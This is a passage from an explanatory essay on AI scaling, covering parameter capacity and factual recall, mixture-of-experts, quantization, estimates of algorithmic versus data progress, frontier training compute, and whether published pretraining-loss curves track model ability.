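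Newer models were not noticeably better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Li estimates a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been about ten times larger if factual recall per parameter had improved as fast as general benchmark performance per parameter. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but cannot reduce the number of bits an arbitrary date takes up.

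The link with size probably looks tighter than it is, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This favours questions on which bigger models do better. Still, the result fits the biography experiments, and it is evidence against expecting better methods to replace size in every area, since they seem to have hardly done so for rare facts.

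### Why larger networks keep rare skills

A larger network can store more, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* gives evidence that size also affects what the network retains from training.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* starts with an artificial mixture of 32 tasks that share one network. Each task has features, which are directions in the input that help predict the answer, and some matter more than others. A feature's value to the network is its importance multiplied by how often its task comes up. The paper proves that, in this setting, the best network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable ones, whichever tasks they belong to.

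Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the examples and another makes up 5%, and that the kth feature of each has importance 1/k². The common task's features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the best feature of the rare task is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features gives all four to the common task. It learns nothing about the rare task, even though a single feature would capture about 60% of it, and more training on the same mixture would not help. A network with room for five features learns the rare task's best feature. (These numbers are invented, but the rule is the one in the paper.)

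Even a network with enough capacity must retain what it learns about a rare task from one appearance to the next. To test this, the researchers withheld the task for up to 1,280 training steps and then showed many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task each time but lost it before the next batch, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Large networks had little left to learn about the common tasks, so the updates for those tasks had become weak, and the rare task's features survived and built up.

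The researchers then looked for the same effect in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained five models of the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed in examples of two made-up tasks, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), written in arbitrary tokens so that the ordinary text would contain nothing similar. The frequency of these examples ranged from roughly 1,000 in every batch to one every ten batches. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task to test whether the models had learned the rule.

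Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and did better on examples they had not seen. Putting a hundred examples in every hundredth batch gave worse results than putting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Measurements of the updates point to the same cause. The researchers compared the updates that all other text made to the neurons used in the comparison task with the direction that would improve the task. A similarity of zero means that the other text does not affect the task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average similarity was almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the model with 20 million parameters, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so the other text kept changing the same neurons at random.

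The paper did not test models above 4 billion parameters or small models trained for unusually long, though developers now train many small models that way. It presents its explanation as one of several reasons why size helps. Within those limits, the evidence is good, because the predicted pattern appeared in the test results, the networks' internal features and the updates.

The case against scale cannot treat capacity and its use as independent, because a network's size partly determines how well it uses its capacity. Some of what looks like better use in a large model is therefore a result of its size.

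Changing the training data can have some of the same effect as using a larger model. In the invented example, raising the rare task from 5% to 7% of the mixture would make it one of the features that the four-feature network stores. The paper suggests that this could be cheaper than a larger model when a developer wants one particular skill. But it can't work for all rare skills at once, because the shares of a mixture add up to 100%.

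### Unused width and the shape of a network

Another way to look for waste is to examine a network's internal signals. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) examined those of feed-forward layers, which can hold up to two thirds of a model's parameters. For each token, a feed-forward layer produces a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's width. If the numbers always rise and fall together, a wide layer carries no more information than a narrow one.

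The directions in which the signals vary were counted in two ways. A strict count gives most weight to the strongest directions, and a more generous count gives the weak ones more weight. If a layer has 100 directions, and one accounts for half the variance while the other 99 share the rest equally, the strict count is about 4 and the generous count about 20.

Jha and Reagen trained models with backbones of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the width of these layers eightfold. The generous count grew almost in proportion to width. The strict count grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60, so doubling the width raised it by only about 33% to 52%. In the largest model, a combined measure of the dimensions in use rose from 36 out of 768 at the narrowest setting to 153 out of 6,144 at the widest, so the share fell from 4.7% to 2.5%.

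These figures are noisy. The same measure was 117 when the layer was twice its narrowest width and only 44 when it was six times as wide. For the standard design, the uncertainty ranges around all three exponents include 1, so the strict count may keep pace with width. Other placements of the normalization layers gave somewhat firmer evidence of slower growth.

It is also unclear whether weak directions are wasted capacity. A feature that matters only for a rare topic will hardly vary across ordinary text, so it will look weak even if it is essential for that topic. The OLMo experiments suggest that the features larger models add are these rare ones. Jha and Reagen acknowledge they have not shown that changes in these measures cause better or worse predictions.

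Their clearest evidence that training affects the use of width comes from a 250-million-parameter model. With normalization after each block of computation, the model had a perplexity of 27.1 at its narrowest setting. Making the feed-forward layers four times as wide raised the perplexity to 1,431, because almost all the variation collapsed into one or two directions. Normalizing the weights of these layers as well lowered the wider model's perplexity to 24.3, better than the narrow model's.

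A developer can also use the same number of parameters for more layers or for wider ones. Parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so doubling the width at a fixed count cuts the number of layers to about a quarter. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth among those tested rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In a curve fitted to all the results, the best depth grows as the 0.46 power of parameter count and the best width as the 0.27 power, so the best shape for a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide.

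This rule can't be extended very far. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it gives about 1,350 layers, while GPT-3 has 96. The paper makes no claim about large-scale training, and it did not match the shapes for compute or tune each depth separately. Kaplan and colleagues, using larger networks, had found that very different shapes came within a few percent of the same loss. Shape probably matters, but there is little sign here that a better shape would put many wasted parameters to use.

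### More parameters without more arithmetic

Mixture-of-experts models can store more facts with little extra arithmetic because each token uses only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. These models replace a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small additional component picks one or a few experts for each token.

Parameters that are idle most of the time store facts almost as well as those used on every token. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters on any token. Ordinary networks stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times as much when it appeared 100 times. As a rough illustration, a model that uses 10 billion of its 100 billion parameters on each token could store about 150 billion bits. An ordinary 10-billion-parameter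 model, which does a similar amount of arithmetic per token, could store 20 billion.

Released models show the same tendency. Among the mixture-of-experts models Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, while active parameters explained only 41%.

Abnar and colleagues looked for the best balance between total and active parameters. They define sparsity as the share of experts not used for each token. With training compute fixed and no limit on total size, raising sparsity lowered the loss up to the highest levels they tried. As sparsity rose, the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Each token therefore took less arithmetic, so the same compute could train the model on more text.

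In practice, memory limits a model's total number of parameters. With that number and the training compute fixed, a sparser model can train on more tokens but does less computation on each, so an intermediate level of sparsity works best. That level rises with the total number of parameters and falls as training compute grows.

At equal loss, sparser models did about as well as denser ones on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks need more computation per token. In support of this, writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters. They caution that their models were small and that the gap in reading comprehension might shrink with more training compute.

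It is hard to say whether the gains from mixture-of-experts come from scale or from a better method, because the method works by making a much larger parameter count computationally practical. Someone comparing models by active parameters would attribute the gain to the method, while someone comparing them by total parameters would attribute most of it to size.

### What rounding and pruning reveal

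If a developer can discard part of a trained model without harming it, that part may have been spare. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each parameter from the 16 bits usually used in training to 8 or 4, making the model smaller and cheaper to run.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits barely reduced the knowledge a network stored, even when it was at full capacity. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Each byte of memory therefore holds 1 bit of knowledge at 16-bit precision, 2 bits at 8-bit and 1.4 bits at 4-bit. With a fixed amount of memory, a developer could store twice as many facts by using twice as many parameters at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit. Morris and colleagues similarly found that training with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

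So each parameter is stored with much more precision than it needs, but this does not mean that the network has parameters to spare. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer of a nearly full network could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, which suggests that the network spreads its facts over many layers.

Low precision during training has a different effect. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and found that fewer bits act like a smaller network. In the scaling law, they replaced the parameter count N with an effective count,

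N × (1 − e^(−P/g)),

where P is the number of bits per parameter and g is a fitted constant. If g were 3, for example, 16 bits would keep over 99% of the parameters effective, 8 bits 93% and 3 bits 63%. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula, with returns that level off as precision rises, for models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters.

Some of the harm from low precision may be unrelated to capacity. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates the loss caused by limits on what a rounded network can represent from the loss caused by less accurate training updates. Rounding that affects only the updates makes training worse but doesn't change which functions the network could represent. Using a single effective parameter count to describe both effects can hide this difference.

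Kumar and colleagues also rounded models' parameters after training and found that rounding hurt performance more the longer a model had trained. The damage grew roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter, so larger models were damaged less when trained on the same amount of text. Once a small model had trained on enough text, training it on more made the rounded version worse. A natural explanation is that longer training packs more information into each parameter, leaving less unused precision for rounding to remove. If so, a network's tolerance to rounding is a rough measure of how much of its capacity is in use.

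More recent evidence weakens that explanation. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights in hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding rose early in training, then stayed nearly level over trillions of tokens until the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of the run, when it jumped. In the paper's own tests with a 160-million-parameter model, rounding did about as much damage after training on 10 billion tokens as on 100 billion, once the learning rate had come down.

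Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated some of the earlier experiments with a different learning-rate schedule. In a 70-million-parameter model, the damage from rounding grew more slowly as the amount of training text increased, and in a 160-million-parameter model it hardly grew at all. Many models trained for longer are damaged more by rounding, but the schedule seems to account for more of this than the amount of text does. Since a developer can change how much rounding damages a model without changing what it trains on, that damage is not a reliable measure of how full the model is.

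The rounding method and the task also matter. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 combinations of model, rounding method and precision on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, the loss in performance ranged from almost none to severe.

Pruning, which removes parts of a network, raises a further problem, because a network can compensate for damage even if none of its parts were idle. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink. To continue correctly, a model must retrieve the name Mary. A small set of components called retrieval heads does most of the retrieving. In models of different sizes, the researchers switched off enough of these heads to reduce support for Mary by the same amount.

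The model with 410 million parameters made up for all of the damage, while in the one with 12 billion, about three quarters of it reached the output. The small model recovered partly because some of its components suppress the retrieved name. When the retrieval heads were damaged, these components had less to act on and suppressed the name less, which restored much of its lead. In the large model, this suppression was much weaker even before the damage, and other components compensated for little of the loss.

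Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend when they rounded the retrieval heads to 4 bits and pruned half of the eligible heads in separate tests. This is consistent with the finding that larger models lose less from rounding at a fixed amount of text, because that finding concerns the total effect of rounding a whole model. Gupta and colleagues instead fixed the size of the initial damage and measured how much of it got through, for one skill only. Their result does cast doubt on using compression tests on small models to estimate how much of a large model is spare.

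## How much progress comes from better methods and data

Rounding and pruning are poor measures of how well a network uses its parameters. To measure progress, developers more often ask how much training compute a given level of ability takes and how fast that amount falls.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. Suppose a developer's old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score and a new recipe needs 10²⁴, which makes the new one three times as efficient. If the developer also trains with ten times as much compute as before, the new model should match one trained with the old recipe on thirty times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the additional compute accounts for 68% of this thirtyfold increase and the better recipe for 32%.

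These gains are usually called "algorithmic progress", which is a little misleading because they include gains from better training text. The multiplication is also valid only if the new recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If that factor changes with scale, "three times as efficient" is true at only one level of compute.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold from *Price of Progress*, an earlier study by Gundlach and colleagues. The close agreement between the three figures offers limited reassurance because the threefold estimate is based on the prices of open models rather than on training compute.

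Anson Ho later collected many more estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found uncertainty ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. These lines are often based on only a handful of models, and some have produced implausible rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. When Ho did this, he assumed that all companies have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate.

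A simpler check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train but does far worse on MMLU. Ho estimates from this that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Including post-training, Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It seems fairly safe to say that efficiency at least doubles each year, but it is hard to be much more precise.

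### Why price, size and training compute give different answers

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the score. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents, whereas the general trend would give a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

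Ability per parameter has also risen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls this capability density and measures it relative to a family of reference models. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among open models doubled every three to four months, or roughly 8-fold to 16-fold a year. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so the weaknesses of the benchmarks also affect the density estimates.

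Both rates are several times faster than the usual estimates for training compute. An example with invented models shows how this can happen without any new method:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Arithmetic per token when answering | 1 | 1/4 |

The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula puts the losses of these two models within about 0.01 of each other. If they also score the same on benchmarks, B has four times A's ability per parameter, and each of its answers costs about a quarter as much. But its training was half as efficient. The developer pays more once, for training, and less for every answer, which makes sense for a model with many users.

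Prices can also fall without any change in the model, because chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins, and engineers find ways to serve more users with the same hardware. According to a November 2026 item by Jason Li in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity did nearly 1.8 times as much. *Price of Progress* tried to remove some of these influences by using only open models and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, and its rate of about threefold a year is much closer to the estimates for training compute.

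The 13-fold figure is therefore the right one for estimating what customers will pay for answers next year, but it would greatly overstate how much training compute developers will save.

### Better text or better models

Training-compute estimates still combine the effect of the text with that of everything else in the training recipe. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argued that forecasters should count the two separately, because a large part of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. Millidge wrote from experience and presented no detailed evidence. In support, Epoch AI's Ho points to the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and to the billions of dollars that AI companies now spend on data. The spending shows that developers believe better data helps, but it doesn't measure how much.

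Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ operations.

The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in their training algorithms, starting values, normalization and how they represent token order, among other things. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web filtered with more sophisticated methods, such as training a second program to predict which pages will improve a model.

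Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks consisting mostly of multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different random starting points because benchmark scores are noisier than losses.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from models. The split is less lopsided on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for 66% of the gain and models for 34%. Multiplying the 12.0 and 3.7 gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years. That is 1.9-fold a year, the product of about 1.5-fold from data and 1.2-fold from models.

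The gains from better text and better recipes were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the year of the text and another for the year of the recipe accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, and some of the rest must be noise. A developer using a 2019 recipe could apparently have gotten most of the benefit of the 2025 text.

Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over unchanged to frontier models, which use millions of times more compute than these experiments did. Small models have limited capacity, so their developers have to choose training data carefully. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that text full of rare facts can crowd out useful knowledge. A large model may be able to learn what matters even from a great deal of poor text.

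Filtering also leaves less text. A developer who keeps only the best pages may have to train on them dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. This is a bigger problem for frontier developers, because they train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends to make their models cheaper to run. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can make up for the shortage.

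However, the experiment could hardly detect the benefit of having more text. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ operations should use a network of about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, so its small size would not have limited a run balanced this way, and the 12-fold gain is probably almost all due to quality. A frontier model would do far worse if limited to 9 billion tokens, so the larger modern collections have a benefit at that scale that small runs can't measure.

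The figure for models is also hard to extrapolate. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and experiments in which every recipe already trains successfully won't measure most of that contribution. Their result is good evidence that cleaner text did more than better architectures for small models trained from scratch, but the proportions could be quite different for large ones.

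### Small new models against large old ones

If training data and methods improve this fast, small new models should often beat large old ones, and Hooker's case against scale centres on such results. Hooker cites Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B, and plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, in which compact models systematically outperform their larger predecessors. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's account of the paper, reports Hooker's argument that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Hooker concludes that returns to compute have become less dependable, and that this makes research on methods interesting again, including for academics who can't afford huge training runs.

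Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than four times the roughly 3.5 trillion used for Falcon 180B. By the 6ND rule, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama-3 8B and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, although it had more than 22 times as many parameters.

Hooker still has a strong example in Falcon. Its developers trained it on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla balance, so they had not wasted compute on an oversized model. Llama-3 8B outperformed it with a fifth of the compute, and better text and methods are the obvious explanation. BLOOM is a much weaker example, because its developers trained it on only about 370 billion tokens, or about 2 per parameter, and used roughly half as much total compute as Llama-3 8B.

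Distillation uses very little compute to copy ability from a large model to a small one, by training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of its larger teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This only works once the large model has been trained, so BERT and DistilBERT together took 103% of BERT's training compute. If ten small models shared the same teacher, each one's share of the total would be 13% of BERT's training compute.

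Leaderboards also give more weight to some abilities than others. A short set of exam questions can show that a small model reasons well, but it tests very little of what the model knows. Li found that models of the same size have barely improved over time at recalling obscure facts. A small new model may well be better than a large old one at most tasks people care about and still have much less room for rare facts.

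Comparing models from the same generation is a better way to measure what size adds. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 alongside the small one. The larger model was trained on much the same text and scored considerably higher. Hooker's examples show that a better training recipe can overcome a large disadvantage in size within a year or two, but a developer who has the better recipe may still gain by also making the model bigger.

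### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that most of the gains came from methods that work equally well at every scale. If they did, better methods could replace compute directly, and a developer could use a threefold gain either to train a better model or to spend less.

Ho and colleagues estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tried to account for that gain by removing the period's main innovations one at a time from small models and measuring how much less efficient training became. The innovations it tested explained less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature added less than another factor of 10. Together they explain less than a factor of 100, which leaves more than 99% of the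 estimated gain unaccounted for.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing part when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the amounts of compute typical of 2017, they estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times, close to the factor of 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the change in architecture.

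Expressed by compute, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Suppose that a developer switches to the Transformer and also increases compute 30-fold, from the lower figure to the higher. Matching the result with an LSTM would take 26 × 30 = 780 times the original compute. How much of that comes from the new architecture depends on which change happens first:

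| | Gain from the Transformer | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture changes first | 6.3-fold | 124-fold |
| Compute increases first | 26-fold | 30-fold |

Even in logarithms, the Transformer's share is 28% in the first case and 49% in the second, because its benefit depends on scale.

Extrapolating from these results explains the very large totals. Between the two measured points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. If that continued up to 10²³ operations, the advantage would exceed 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the Transformer and Chinchilla's more even division of compute between model size and training text. According to the summary in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, innovations whose benefits did not depend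 on scale make up less than 10% of the total. Rapid efficiency gains could therefore come largely from using a few old ideas with more and more compute.

This is a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the curve has to hold for another million-fold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase multiplied the advantage by 2 instead of 2.6, the final figure would be about 2,400, less than a fifth as large. Ho raises the same concern, and adds that models kept improving during 2025 although training compute grew little. Better data seems a more likely cause of that improvement than methods that need scale to work. The follow-up *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed. This is higher than the 1.2-fold a year from models in Patel and Han's experiment, but both are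 far below the headline rates.

Efficiency figures from AI companies may have a similar bias, though probably a smaller one. In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the company would calculate a gain of about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain from the new methods without more compute, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, a gain of 2.5-fold. The two figures are close because compute grows only modestly between measurements. Comparing methods across a thousandfold increase in compute, as studies of long periods do, can inflate the gain much more.

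### Removing obstacles to scaling

Some methods gain value with scale, plausibly because they remove problems that small models barely have. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Millidge, 2026) argues that removing such problems is the main purpose of architecture research, and that small reductions in loss at a fixed size are secondary.

Residual connections, for example, help deep networks much more than shallow ones, because training a deep network may fail without them. During training, each layer passes a correction signal back to the layer before it. If every layer multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers, and if every layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Over 5 layers, the same factors shrink the signal to 59% of its original size or increase it by 61%, which does little harm. Residual connections largely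 solve the problem by having each layer add its output to a running total instead of replacing that total.

Other methods follow the same pattern. Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, can become unstable because it relies on scores that grow with the size of the network. Normalizing the inputs to those scores has little effect on loss in small models, but Millidge considers it vital for stable training in large ones. Mixture-of-experts models relax a limit on computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. The largest have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter on every token.

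Sometimes the hardware is the obstacle. When a model writes a token, it has to read stored information about every earlier token, and with long texts the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. Letting several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, share this stored information reduces how much the chips must read. Millidge credits such methods with extending the usable length of text from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Pretraining loss on short passages would show almost none of this benefit.

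Millidge thinks these obstacles begin as small inefficiencies that compound as models grow, and are rarely absolute limits. That would explain why a method's measured benefit rises gradually with scale, as the Transformer's does. It also means that removing one obstacle eventually exposes the next. For instance, residual connections only postpone the problem with depth, and researchers are working on replacements for them.

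The experiments support this account only in part. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes Adam, the training algorithm that most developers adopted, as one of the advances that made scaling possible, and simpler algorithms as inadequate. But Gundlach and colleagues found that neither Adam's advantage over one such algorithm nor a modern Transformer's advantage over an early one grew with compute. They ran their tests at 10¹⁸ operations or less, where many of the obstacles Millidge describes might not yet appear. Larger experiments could settle this, but they are expensive, and the companies best able to run them seldom publish the results.

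Better training text often substitutes for compute, at least in small models. Residual connections and mixture-of-experts designs tend to help more as compute increases, so a developer who invented such a method but kept its models small would miss most of the benefit.

### Frontier models with modest training runs

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used for the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. According to a Chinese-language report on the figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan says total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss because efficiency has improved so fast in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer might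 stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any single run.

The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have since brought a threefold gain in efficiency. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ operations but would need more to match Fable 5.2.

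*The Scaling Paradox* puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model just under the limit used at most five times as much. If efficiency rose threefold a year in the three and a half years after GPT-4's release, it rose about 47-fold, and scale accounted for at most 30% of the growth in effective compute. At twofold a year, scale's maximum share would be 40%, and at tenfold a year 17%. The comparison involves models from two companies and relies on uncertain rates, but efficiency contributed more than scale in each case. The training compute of a single model therefore does not appear to have been the main source of progress in this period.

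A rule based on training compute becomes less strict as efficiency improves. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for their frontier-model requirements at 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵.

Anthropic still needs a lot of compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, about 1.4% of that quarter's total, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Serving customers presumably takes up much of the rest, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need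 it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Finding better methods therefore also takes compute, which the figure for a finished model leaves out. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and compute is of no use without ideas to test. In this model, quadrupling labour alone speeds up progress only 2.1-fold, and quadrupling compute alone speeds it up 1.9-fold. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, though Tadepalli argues that the paper's main conclusion does not depend on them. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. After allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic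 would have bought to keep up with its faster researchers, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

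## Whether lower loss means greater ability

If training compute is now a poor guide to a model's ability, pretraining loss is the obvious alternative. It reflects the combined effect of a model's size, training text and training methods, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of several years of their own models, so outsiders can now compare them with benchmark scores.

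### How the companies measure loss

OpenAI tests each base model on the same held-out text, which comes from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in the published series, starting with GPT-3.5. Private code suits this purpose because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, call their codebase the best held-out text they have found, and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

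Anthropic also uses its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of Kaplan's article, readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values. One company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict, and a model with a loss of 0.8 on that code could then be weaker than a model with a loss of 0.9 on the other company's. Code is also more predictable than prose. The loss in OpenAI's series falls from about 0.99 to 0.76, well below the floor of 1.69 that the Chinchilla formula gives for general text. With natural logarithms, as in Raschka's explanation of the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

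Loss values from one company can also be misleading if the tokenizer changes. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a new one splits it into 950. If a model predicts the file equally well with both, a loss of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer becomes about 0.95 with the new one, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the base model probably improved more between those two releases than the series suggests. The held-out text is also a small sample, as OpenAI admits.

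Another objection, from Toby Ord, is that recent models train on more code, so their losses on code would fall even if they had not improved much in general. Ivanov checked this for 19 open reasoning models by measuring their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed the results. OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did, but the objection now looks less serious.

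A developer could also change the loss deliberately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A subtler method would be to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. The loss on each appearance of that token would then be 13.8, which would add almost 0.14 to the average, more than half of the total fall in OpenAI's series.

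Developers would have a reason to do this if they had agreed to a limit on loss, as OpenAI proposes. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would catch crude attempts by reading the training code and data and briefly training the model to see whether hidden ability comes back. Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once for good reasons unrelated to the limit.

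### The abilities that appeared at each level

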